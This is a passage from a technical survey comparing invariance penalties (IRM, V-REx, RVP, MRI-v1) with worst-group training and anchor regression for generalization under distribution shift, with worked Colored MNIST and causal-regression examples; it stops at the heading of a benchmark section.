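IRM uses only shape, but IRMv1 depends on color even more than ERM does. When shape and color agree, IRMv1 is overconfident: it outputs 0.96 in the direction of the label they indicate, while the best outputs in the two training environments are 0.95 and 0.93. When they disagree, it is underconfident, with an output of 0.29 in the direction of the shape, while the best outputs are 0.38 and 0.50. Rescaling all the outputs would improve one case and worsen the other, and these effects cancel in both environments.

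More environments would not help if color agreed with the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. But all three models classify every example by its shape, so they have the same accuracy, and the failure here is only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

### Minimax REx and V-REx

Risk extrapolation (REx) works on the risks directly. Its minimax version keeps GroupDRO's maximum over mixtures of environments but allows negative weights:

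max over λ of λ₁R₁(θ) + … + λ_mR_m(θ), where the weights sum to 1 and each is at least λ_min.

To find the maximum, give every environment the smallest allowed weight and put the remaining 1 − mλ_min on the one with the highest risk. The objective is therefore

(1 − mλ_min) × (highest risk) + λ_min × (sum of all risks).

At λ_min = 0, the objective is the highest risk in any environment, which is GroupDRO with environments as groups. At λ_min = 1/m, it is the average risk. A negative λ_min subtracts some of the risk in environments other than the worst one, so a model gains less from doing well in easy environments.

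Negative weights can describe environments beyond those in training. Color predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Weights of 2 and −1 give an environment where it is correct 2 × 80% − 90% = 70% of the time, and weights of 8 and −7 give 10%, as in the test environment. But not every such combination is a valid probability distribution. If an image type makes up 10% of the first environment and 30% of the second, weights of 2 and −1 would give it a probability of −10%.

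*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* recommends a simpler version, V-REx, as more stable and effective:

min over θ of R₁(θ) + … + R_m(θ) + β × variance of (R₁(θ), …, R_m(θ)).

The table compares the color-only and shape-only models from the IRMv1 example, assuming that the shape model recognizes every digit. Lower values are better.

| Objective | Color only | Shape only |
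|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| GroupDRO (λ_min = 0) | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Minimax REx, λ_min = −1 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| V-REx, β = 100 | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| IRMv1, β = 100 | 2.35 | 1.12 |

V-REx also limits the worst training risk. *ProME* (2026) uses the fact that the highest of m risks is at most their average plus √((m − 1) × variance). This bound covers only the training environments.

V-REx avoids IRMv1's failure in Kamath and colleagues' example. For models that treat the two labels symmetrically, the training risks are equal only if the model ignores color or if its output when shape and color agree and its output when they disagree add up to 2.5. The second option gives a risk of at least 0.28, compared with 0.18 for using shape alone.

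### Raising the risk on easy environments

V-REx can increase a model's loss on the environments where it does best. In the gradient of the objective, the weight of environment e is

1 + (2β/m)(R_e − R̄),

where R̄ is the average risk. This weight is negative if R_e is below the average by more than m/(2β). For the color-only model and β = 100, the weights are about 9.7 where color is right 80% of the time and −7.7 where it is right 90% of the time. Training therefore raises the risk in the second environment, which the model can do by relying less on color.

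In research on fairness, this would count as leveling down. The justification here is that the gap in risk shows the model relies on a feature that may fail elsewhere, so accepting a higher training loss can lead to a lower loss in a new environment.

But a gap in risk can also come from noise. In the example of the two laboratories, the correct model has risks of 1 and 4, and V-REx can lower its penalty by making the model's predictions worse for the more accurate laboratory. IRM does not have this problem, because extra noise leaves the average label for given features unchanged. The REx paper reports that V-REx does poorly on linear problems whose noise varies between environments.

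Equal risks also don't guarantee good features. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained networks on Colored MNIST to keep the two training risks similar but high. The networks did not use the digits. At one point in training they matched the label to the color, and at another they did the reverse. The risk term in V-REx is meant to exclude such solutions, but it has little relative weight when β is very large.

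### Variance or standard deviation

Xie and colleagues propose Risk Variance Penalization (RVP), which replaces the variance in V-REx's penalty with the standard deviation. RVP minimizes the average risk plus β times the standard deviation of the risks. With two environments, this objective equals that of minimax REx when β = 1 − 2λ_min, so β = 1 gives GroupDRO and β = 3 corresponds to λ_min = −1.

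With more than two environments, the β that makes RVP match GroupDRO depends on the model, although the two methods have been described as equivalent in general. For example, one model might have risks of 0, 0 and 1 and another risks of 0, 1 and 1. GroupDRO gives both a value of 1. RVP needs β = 1.41 to give the same value for the first model and β = 0.71 for the second.

Xie and colleagues also suggest a way to choose β. If the m training environments are a random sample from a larger population, setting β = 1.96/√m makes the RVP objective an upper bound on the average risk in that population with about 97.5% probability. For three environments, β is 1.13. The calculation relies on the central limit theorem, which gives a poor approximation for three environments, and it treats the model as fixed in advance. The bound also applies to the average risk over new environments, not the worst.

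Whether a penalty can completely remove a spurious feature depends on whether it uses the variance or the standard deviation. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) analyzes how the weight on such a feature changes as the penalty grows. For a small weight b, both the reduction in training loss and the gap between environments are roughly proportional to b, so the variance is proportional to b². If the reduction is 0.2b and the penalty is βb², the best weight is 0.1/β, which shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero. RVP penalizes the standard deviation, which is proportional to b, so by the same argument it can remove the feature at a finite β.

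Wang and colleagues find the gradual decline for V-REx both in their theory and in small networks. IRMv1 is less predictable and therefore harder to tune, because a stronger penalty can increase reliance on the spurious feature, and large penalties can cause sudden drops.

### What the theorems guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues' main guarantee is for linear models. It assumes that the label is a linear function of some hidden variables, plus zero-mean noise independent of them. The input is a linear mixture of these variables and others that may be spurious, and the variables that determine the label must be recoverable from it. Suppose the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them. If there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, any linear predictor using such a representation that is invariant across them is also invariant across all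 environments that satisfy these assumptions.

This takes eight environments for d = 10 and r = 5, and 911 for d = 1,000 and r = 100. Arjovsky and colleagues call the requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They tried to prove a similar result for non-linear models but could not.

REx includes a theorem about linear causal models, in which each variable is a linear function of its causes plus noise. The theorem assumes that the inputs include every cause of the label, that environments differ only through interventions that each set one input to a chosen value, and that the label is equally noisy for all inputs. If the training environments include three different values for each input, a linear model with exactly the same squared-error risk in every environment must have the true causal coefficients.

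In the proof, an intervention sets a variable to x. The model's average error is then linear in x, so its expected squared error is quadratic in x. A non-constant quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so equal risks at three values of x mean that the error does not depend on x. A model with wrong coefficients fails this test for at least one variable.

Few real datasets come close to meeting these premises. A problem with 100 input variables would need 300 interventions, and collecting photographs from two countries is not a controlled intervention. A second theorem drops the assumption of linearity but requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs, of which there are infinitely many.

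### When there are too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) work out how many environments IRM needs in a simple classification model. Given the label, some features follow the same normal distribution in every environment. The others, called environmental features, have means that depend on both the label and the environment. Even with unlimited data and a linear model, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only if there are more environments than environmental features.

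An example with two environments and two environmental features shows why. The label is −1 or 1, and each feature has a variance of 1. For label 1, the features average (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in the other, and for label −1 these averages change sign. Neither feature alone is invariant, but their sum averages 4 for label 1 and −4 for label −1 in both environments. The sum counts as invariant because the same classifier on it is best in both. Adding the sum to the truly invariant features lowers the risk, so IRM uses it. In a new environment where the features average (1, −3) for label 1, the sum averages −2, so its relation to the label has reversed. V-REx doesn't prevent this failure because the sum leads to equal risks in the two training environments.

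A third environment with those averages would reveal the problem. But photographs can differ in hundreds of ways, and few datasets have hundreds of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can have lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

For non-linear models, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a predictor that uses the invariant features wherever the environmental ones look like those in training, and otherwise predicts the same as ERM. With 100 environmental dimensions, it can differ from the best invariant predictor on fewer than four training examples in a million, which makes its IRM penalty tiny. Yet in an environment far enough from those in training, it makes the same predictions as ERM on almost every example. If the correlations reverse strongly enough there, it can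 be wrong more than 97% of the time.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorize them. By contrast, photographs of cows from two countries overlap heavily, because both sets include cows on grass and cows on sand. The theorem still shows that a low penalty in training is weak evidence of invariance far from the training data.

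Kamath and colleagues also prove a more favorable result. If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and their probabilities are analytic functions of the quantities that vary between environments, then almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant in all environments. An analytic function's values on any small interval determine it everywhere. A function that is merely continuous can change outside the range the training environments cover, so even infinitely many of them may not be enough. For IRMv1's weaker notion of invariance, the proof requires a continuous range of training environments.

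Identifying all the invariant predictors does not settle which one to use. In another of their examples, two features are invariant. One gives a risk of 0.47 in every environment, while the other's risk ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the second feature does better in all the training environments, IRM selects it, although its worst-case risk is higher.

### Sampling noise

Exact invariance rarely holds in a finite sample. Kamath and colleagues consider three environments. Shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in all three, while color disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. IRM finds the shape-based predictor. They then change the rates slightly, as sampling would, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% for shape and 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2% for color. The strict version of IRMv1 then gives a model that always outputs zero.

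A moderate β allows such differences, but it also allows some spurious features. The right value depends on the amount of data, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, as the penalty increased, it began to damage stable features sooner with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192.

### Replies and repairs

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) traces IRMv1's failures to the form of its condition. For squared error, a zero penalty means that the average of output times label equals the average squared output in each environment. Both averages can still vary between environments, so the condition does not keep any quantity constant. Huh and Baidya's method, MRI-v1, requires the average of output times label to be the same in all environments.

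This works in Kamath and colleagues' example. The average of shape times label is 0.8 in both training environments, but the average of color times label is 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other, so a linear model can meet the new condition only by giving color a weight of zero. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features from linear models when the environments differ enough and outnumber the spurious dimensions. Their result requires about as many environments as Rosenfeld and colleagues' does, but the features need not be normally distributed.

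MRI-v1 depends on the label having the same distribution in every environment. In the two-variable example that Arjovsky and colleagues use to introduce IRM, the label's variance changes between environments, so MRI-v1 would reject the correct causal predictor. MRI-v1 is therefore better suited than IRM to some kinds of shift and less suited to others.

Another repair addresses cases in which the invariant features completely determine the label. A spurious feature may then add nothing to accuracy, but IRM's objective does not penalize the model for using it. According to the documentation of *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from changing sources, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) add an information bottleneck, which penalizes the amount of information in the representation. The documentation also cites a study of natural language inference in which IRM improved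 little on ERM.

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) applies both penalties to probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a language model's internal activations. Its IRM penalty is the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to a rescaling of the probe's output, and its V-REx penalty is the variance of the probe's losses. A linear probe is closer than a deep network to the models in the theorems, but the theorems still require many different environments.

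Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited". He still defends invariance as a principle and blames two practical obstacles. The two-level problem is hard to optimize, and a label carries only a few bits of information, too little to show which features a model used.

He suggests looking for invariance in the written answers of language models instead. The model would list perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answer from each of them, and then extract what the answers have in common. For a medical question, the same model could answer as a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers had nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

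This proposal includes no experiments, and it has a problem similar to the one IRM has when there are too few environments. Lopez-Paz notes that different roles played by one model are not independent sources, so they cannot reveal an error present throughout its training data. He recommends adding other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

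## Where worst-group training and invariance penalties disagree

GroupDRO and the invariance penalties can produce models that rely on different features, even when the training environments are the same. On Colored MNIST, a model trained with GroupDRO over environments relies on color, while models trained with V-REx or IRM mostly ignore it. Which is better depends on the test distribution, because GroupDRO prepares a model for mixtures of the training environments, while the penalties prepare it for certain environments beyond those mixtures.

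### Test environments outside every mixture

GroupDRO protects only against mixtures of its training distributions, and a test environment can lie outside these mixtures. If a spurious feature lowers a model's risk in every training environment, it also lowers the highest of those risks, so GroupDRO keeps the feature even though it may be misleading in the test environment.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes the difference geometrically. GroupDRO finds the best classifier for an unknown test distribution within the *convex hull* of the training distributions, which is the set of all their mixtures. Invariant learning instead extrapolates the changes between training environments. In Colored MNIST, the test distribution lies outside the hull, because color and label agree between 80% and 90% of the time in every mixture of the training environments but only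 10% of the time at test.

The guarantee for worst-case training can extend somewhat beyond the convex hull. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) describes a result for regression that also covers environments where the average label for each input is a mixture of the averages in training. This larger set still excludes the Colored MNIST test environment, because among red images the label that goes with red is correct 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time at test.

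Worst-case training may still help in a test environment where its guarantee isn't known to hold. In *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) study principal component analysis, which compresses data into a few dimensions. Their guarantee covers new domains whose covariance matrix lies in the convex hull of the training covariances. They also tested one worst-case method on measurements of carbon, water and energy exchange from ecosystems around the world, training on some regions and testing on others, with nothing to ensure that the test regions met this condition. Across 20 ways of splitting the regions, the method raised the lowest share of variance explained in any unseen region by a median of 16.6%, relative to pooling the data.

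### Robust solutions as weighted averages

Arjovsky and colleagues support the case against worst-group training with a theorem, their Proposition 2. It concerns any objective of the form

min over θ of max over e of [ R_e(θ) − r_e ],

where r_e is a fixed baseline for environment e. Baselines of zero give GroupDRO over environments, and the lowest achievable risks give the excess-risk objective. Under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of a weighted sum of the risks, λ₁R₁(θ) + … + λ_mR_m(θ), for some non-negative weights.

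The proof introduces a number M and minimizes it subject to R_e(θ) − r_e ≤ M for every environment. The Lagrangian of this problem is

M + Σ_e λ_e [ R_e(θ) − r_e − M ].

At the solution, the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to θ is zero. Since M and the baselines don't depend on θ, this gives Σ_e λ_e ∇R_e(θ) = 0, so θ is a stationary point of the weighted sum Σ_e λ_e R_e. The derivative with respect to M, 1 − Σ_e λ_e, must also be zero, so the weights sum to one.

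Changing the baselines can therefore change the weights, but the solution remains a point where ordinary training on some fixed mixture could stop. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that robust learning would never discover the invariance they want. This conclusion also requires that the invariant model not be a stationary point for any mixture of the training distributions. This is true in their example, but it can fail when the same data are divided differently.

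### Color or shape

The error rates of two rules are enough to compare the objectives on Colored MNIST. One rule predicts the label from color alone, and the other recognizes every digit and predicts the label from its shape.

| Rule | Error, first training environment | Error, second training environment | Error at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

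GroupDRO selects color because color's worst training error is 20%, compared with 25% for the alternative. No choice of mixture weights or baselines would change this, because color has the lower error in both environments.

A model that can use both features should also follow color when color and shape predict different labels. In the first environment, only color is correct on 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of the images, and only shape is correct on 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%. Color's advantage is larger in the second environment.

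V-REx adds β times the variance of the two errors to their sum. The total is 0.30 + 0.0025β for color and 0.50 for shape, so V-REx selects shape when β is above 80.

Minimax REx allows weights as low as λ_min, so its objective is 0.20 − 0.10λ_min for color and 0.25 for shape. It selects shape when λ_min is below −0.5. At −0.5, the most extreme weights are 1.5 and −0.5, which describe an environment where color errs on 25% of the images, as often as shape does. Minimax REx therefore selects shape if its uncertainty set includes environments where color is the worse rule, even if the set does not include the actual test environment.

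GroupDRO selects color here because color has a lower error than shape in every training environment. Suppose shape erred on only 18% of the images. Color would have the lower average error, 15%, so ERM would select it. But color's worst error, 20%, would be higher than shape's, so GroupDRO would select shape.

The penalties can also fail to reject a spurious feature. If color erred on 15% of the images in both training environments, the variance would be zero and V-REx would select color for any β. IRM would not reject color either, because color would have the same relation to the label in both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors.

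### Results with trained networks

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports the accuracy of neural networks on the same data. The table gives percentages, and the ± values show the variation between runs.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| GroupDRO over environments | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
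| Minimax REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

GroupDRO relies on color almost as much as ERM does. The three penalties come within seven points of the accuracy of a network that never sees color. They differ by at most 2.6 points, which is about as much as IRM's accuracy varies between runs.

The penalties' test accuracies are too favorable because they depend on settings tuned on the test set. The REx experiments reused the settings from Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM experiments and changed only the penalty. The results show that a penalty can stop a model from relying on color when working settings are already known, but not that those settings could be found from the training environments.

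The REx paper reports the best results when the invariance penalty becomes strong after about 100 epochs. If the penalty becomes strong too early, the network has not learned useful features, and the penalty pushes it toward giving the same answer for every image. If it becomes strong too late, the network has begun to memorize the training images. In the paper's experiments, long training with ERM alone made both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties very small. GroupDRO has the same problem with networks that fit every training image.

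The paper suggests raising the penalty when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to grow. This requires no test data, because the validation images can have the same color correlation as the training images. But the suggestion is based on training runs on Colored MNIST, and the paper leaves testing it on another task to future work.

A test environment could also be worse than one with 90% color errors. If color always disagreed with the label, a rule that predicts the label from color alone would be wrong on every image. *Partial Transportability* found that GroupDRO's worst-case risk on its Colored MNIST task is much larger than benchmarks suggest.

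### The same images in different groups

Suppose we instead pool the two training environments and sort the images by color and label. This gives four groups, two in which color agrees with the label and two in which it disagrees.

| Rule | Groups where color agrees | Groups where color disagrees | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

GroupDRO now selects shape. Predicting from shape gives the same error rate in all four groups because the random color assignment depends only on the final label, not on the digit. If the environments are equally large, 15% of the images are in the groups where color disagrees with the label, so GroupDRO has plenty of examples from them.

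The test environment is now inside the convex hull, because it is a mixture that gives 90% of the weight to the groups where color doesn't match the label. Any other strength of color correlation corresponds to another mixture. As with the cow photographs sorted by background, this assumes that the images within a group look alike in every environment.

Proposition 2 still applies, but it is no longer an objection to worst-group training, because the invariant rule is now the best one for some mixtures. With equal weights on the four groups, the color rule is wrong half the time and the shape rule a quarter of the time, so simple balancing would also select shape.

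Grouping the images by label alone does not work, because a classifier that uses color is wrong on 15% of the images in each group, and GroupDRO selects it again. Finding the useful grouping requires either someone who suspects color or a method that can infer the groups. Waterbirds comes with such groups, so GroupDRO can succeed there without extrapolating. The choice of groups provides the information that invariance methods try to infer from differences between environments.

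IRM could not use the four groups as its environments. Every image in a group has the same label, so the best classifier for that group predicts that label whatever the features. IRM requires one classifier that is best in every environment, but no classifier is best in both a group with label 0 and a group with label 1. IRM therefore needs environments that contain both labels, while GroupDRO needs groups that isolate the cases where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

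### A cause, an effect and two noise levels

V-REx and IRM agree on Colored MNIST, but they can also disagree with each other. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce IRM with an example that has three variables:

- X₁ is random, with mean 0 and variance σ².
- The label is Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ².
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1.

X₁ is thus a cause of the label and X₂ is an effect of it. The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The model predicts aX₁ + bX₂, and its squared-error risk is

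R(a, b) = σ² [ (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² ] + b².

**GroupDRO.** The expression in square brackets is never negative, so the environment with σ² = 20 always has the highest risk, or ties for it. GroupDRO therefore minimizes the risk in that environment alone. The best a for a given b is 1 − b, which leaves a risk of 20(1 − b)² + b². This is lowest at b = 20/21 and a = 1/21, which puts nearly all the weight on the effect.

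A very large V-REx penalty pushes the two risks to be equal. They are equal only if the expression in brackets is zero, which requires b = 1 and a = 0, so the model uses the effect alone.

**IRM.** If the model uses only X₁, its best coefficient is 1 in both environments. If it also uses X₂, the best coefficients depend on σ². IRMv1's condition leads to the same answer. Its derivative is zero when

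σ² [ (a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b) ] = b².

The left side is proportional to σ² and the right side does not depend on σ², so both must be zero. This gives b = 0 and either a = 0 or a = 1. The solution with a = 1 has the lower risk.

The table compares these solutions with ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments. In the last column, X₂ is fixed at 10 regardless of the label.

| Method | a | b | Risk, σ² = 10 | Risk, σ² = 20 | Risk, σ² = 0.1 | Risk, σ² = 20 and X₂ = 10 |
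|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1/16 | 15/16 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 125.5 |
| GroupDRO | 1/21 | 20/21 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 128.8 |
| V-REx, very large β | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 140.0 |
| IRM | 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 0.10 | 20.0 |

Arjovsky and colleagues want a model that stays reliable under any change to X₂. Of the four methods, only IRM meets this standard, since its risk is unaffected when X₂ stops following the label. V-REx does worst because it relies on X₂, which is an effect of the label and the only input that keeps the risk constant when the label's noise changes.

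Although IRM succeeds, its training risks are 10 to 20 times as high as those of the other methods. If only σ² changes, GroupDRO's solution has a lower risk than IRM's whenever σ² is above about 0.91, however far it is from the training range. At σ² = 1,000, GroupDRO's risk is about 3.2 and IRM's is about 1,000. These risks do not support the claim by Arjovsky and colleagues that robust learning works well for noise levels between those in training, while IRM works well for all noise levels.

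IRM is better when σ² is very small or when the way X₂ depends on the label changes after training. The relation between X₂ and the label never changes during training, so the data alone give no reason to expect a later change. The expectation comes from assuming that the mechanism producing X₂ may change while the average label for a given cause stays the same.

V-REx gives the best possible protection against unlimited changes in σ², because the risk of any other linear model grows without limit as σ² does. A method called causal Dantzig requires the average product of each input and the prediction error to be the same in every environment. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) presents this condition as a way to recover causal relationships, but in this example it leads to the same solution as V-REx, which puts all the weight on the effect.

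The outcome for V-REx reverses if σ² is fixed and the noise in the effect, X₂, has a different variance in each environment. The last term of the risk is then b² times that variance, so the risks are equal only if b = 0. Minimizing the risk with b = 0 gives a = 1, the causal solution.

The REx paper's simulations fit this pattern. When the noise in the effects varied, IRM and REx both estimated the model's weights with squared errors below 0.01. In one version where the noise in the label varied, the error in the weights on the effects was 0.10 for IRM and 19.2 for REx.

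Subtracting each environment's label variance from its risk did not solve the problem. In the two-variable example, that variance is 2σ², and a model that always predicts zero satisfies V-REx's condition after the subtraction. Subtracting only σ², the noise that X₁ cannot explain, would make V-REx choose a = 1 and b = 0, but this requires knowing how much of each environment's risk is noise.

### When the mix of inputs changes too

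Under pure covariate shift, where only the frequency of inputs changes, all the input features together are already invariant, so IRM has no features to remove. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that in this case ERM and IRM reach the same solution with unlimited data and need similar amounts of data to get close to it.

The methods differ when the features include effects of the label or when a hidden variable influences both a feature and the label. For linear and polynomial models with enough environments, Ahuja and colleagues proved that IRM gets close to the invariant predictor, while ERM remains biased even with unlimited data. They tested this on the original Colored MNIST, where color is an effect of the label, and on three new versions. IRM did much better than ERM on the original and on the two versions with hidden common causes.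 On the third version, which had only covariate shift, neither was clearly better.

V-REx can respond to covariate shift because it compares risks, and risks depend on which inputs are common. A toy example in the REx paper shows how. There are two kinds of input, A and B, each with its own correct answer, but the model is too simple to tell them apart. It can only choose the probability p of answering "A". Let a wrong answer cost 3 on an input of kind A and 1 on an input of kind B. If a share q of the inputs is of kind A, the risk is

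3q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

Suppose q is 0.4 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other. ERM and GroupDRO both choose p = 1, with risks of 0.6 and 0.4. V-REx with a very large penalty chooses p = 0.75, the only value that makes the risks equal, and its risk is 0.75 for any q. This is worse than p = 1 in both training environments but better in a new one with no inputs of kind A, where p = 1 has a risk of 1. Over all possible values of q, 0.75 is the lowest worst-case risk that any p can achieve. The higher training risk is worth accepting only if the proportions might change that much.

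The REx paper also tested covariate shift combined with a changing color correlation. It made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differ in one of these ways:

- the share of digits from 0 to 4
- the share of particular digits within each class
- the share of two versions of each color

V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRM in all three variants, averaged over three runs with the settings from the original IRM experiments. Because those settings might have been bad for IRM, a further experiment used 340 random combinations of settings for each amount of shift. When the environments differed strongly, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did in 4.4% of the trials for the first variant, 23.7% for the second and 2.0% for the third.

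These results favor V-REx, but it rarely worked. In two of the three variants, fewer than one combination in twenty did better than guessing. When the environments differed less, V-REx had the lower success rate, because it more often learned degenerate rules such as predicting the opposite of the color.

The better penalty therefore depends on why the risks differ. V-REx can help if the model poorly fits inputs that are common in one environment, while IRM is the better choice if that environment's labels are just noisier.

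### The difficulty of extrapolating risks

Negative weights extend GroupDRO beyond mixtures of the training environments, but they make the optimization harder. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) shows that subtracting one convex loss from another can destroy convexity. In a simplified version of the paper's example, two environments have losses θ² and θ⁴ + θ²/2, which are both convex and never negative. Weights of 2 and −1 give 1.5θ² − θ⁴, which is not convex and equals −10 at θ = 2.

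They study a game with many rounds. In each round, a learner commits to a model and an adversary then chooses the test environment. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight.

If the adversary can choose only mixtures, the lowest regret any learner can guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. ERM, retrained on all the environments so far, achieves this. If the adversary can also use negative weights and respond to the learner's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret per round will shrink to zero. If the adversary must fix all its choices in advance, that guarantee becomes possible, but achieving it is NP-hard. A noisy variant of ERM achieves the best possible rate if it can solve the hard optimization problems involved. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that no method can improve on ERM in this game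 without further assumptions.

After the two Colored MNIST training environments, the color rule has a total error of 0.30 and the shape rule 0.50, so ERM uses color. If the test environment comes next, the totals become 1.20 for color and 0.75 for shape, and ERM switches to shape when it retrains with the new data. ERM therefore recovers after one bad round. Invariance penalties are meant for that first round, when nobody has data from the new environment yet.

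*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance. It extrapolates IRM's penalty, rather than the risks, to simulate more diverse training environments, though this diversity still comes from the original environments. The paper reports improvements in small simulations and with overparameterized models.

### Anchor regression

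For some linear models, an invariance penalty exactly equals a worst-case risk. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a method that lets the user choose how far to extrapolate. An *anchor* is a variable, such as the experimental batch or the location, that influences the data from outside and that researchers can observe in training.

If the anchor divides the data into environments, each prediction error has two parts: the average error in its environment and the deviation from that average. Anchor regression minimizes

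average squared deviation + γ × average squared environment mean.

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalizes models whose predictions are systematically too high in some environments and too low in others. As γ grows without limit, the method becomes instrumental-variables regression, which recovers the causal effect under additional assumptions.

The theorem assumes that each variable is a linear function of the other variables, the anchor and independent noise. The anchor shifts some variables, which in turn shift others. Under these assumptions, the objective for any linear model equals the model's highest squared-error risk over all shifts in the same directions as those in training, with sizes up to a limit that grows with √γ.

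One of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples makes the equality easy to check. The anchor A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and H is a hidden variable with variance 1. The other variables are

X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise,

where both noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but X also carries information about H, so least squares gives it a larger coefficient. If the model predicts bX, its anchor objective is

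(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)².

If we replace A with a fixed shift t, the risk is the same expression with t² in place of γ. The highest risk over all shifts with t² ≤ γ therefore equals the anchor objective for every b. The best coefficient is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

| γ | b | Risk, no shift | Risk, t² = 5 | Risk, t² = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
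| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| unlimited (causal effect) | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With γ = 5, the model has the lowest possible worst-case risk for shifts up to √5 (about 2.24), more than twice the size of those in training. It remains better than the causal model up to a shift of about 3.5. The causal model is the safest choice against unlimited shifts in X, but it is unnecessarily conservative for moderate ones.

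The other methods would give only the least-squares solution here. The environments with A = −1 and A = 1 have the same risk for every b, so GroupDRO minimizes that shared risk and V-REx's penalty is always zero. IRMv1's penalty is also zero at the least-squares solution. The environments differ only in their average errors, which have opposite signs. In the earlier example with two noise levels, the average errors are all zero, so anchor regression reduces to least squares, while V-REx's penalty has a strong effect.

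Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend anchor regression to changes in variance. Their method, DRIG, minimizes

(lowest risk) + γ × (average amount by which the environments' risks exceed the lowest).

It assumes linear relationships and a reference environment whose noise is no larger in any direction than the noise in the other environments. Under these assumptions, the solution minimizes the worst-case risk over a set of test environments that expands as γ grows.

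In the example with a cause, an effect and two noise levels, DRIG's objective equals the risk at σ² = 10 + 5γ. Setting γ = 1 gives the ERM solution, γ = 2 gives GroupDRO's, and letting γ grow without limit gives V-REx's. Minimax REx's objective equals the risk at σ² = 20 − 10λ_min. The methods therefore differ here only in the largest noise level they protect against. For GroupDRO, this is the highest level in the training data, and it has no setting to raise it.

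IRM's solution is not on this path. It protects against changes in how X₂ depends on the label, and extrapolating from differences in σ², however far, does not produce that protection.

The causal model is not always the safest either. In another of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples, the shift affects the hidden variable H instead of X. The true causal effect then predicts worse than least squares and anchor regression for shifts of every size, because it doesn't use the information X contains about H.

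The guarantees of anchor regression and DRIG assume linear relationships among measured variables, so they do not apply directly to networks that classify images. Users also have to choose γ. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb suggest choosing it using data from the test environment or, if none are available, expert knowledge of how large the shifts might be.

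## Results on benchmarks

The worked examples use data built to separate the objectives cleanly. Real datasets rarely separate them so well, and every method has settings that can determine whether it works, such as the penalty strength in IRM and V-REx. A fair comparison therefore has to tune all the methods equally, including ERM. Several research groups have run such comparisons since 2020, mostly with ResNet-50 and BERT. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the differences between methods matter more here than the scores.

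### SubpopBench

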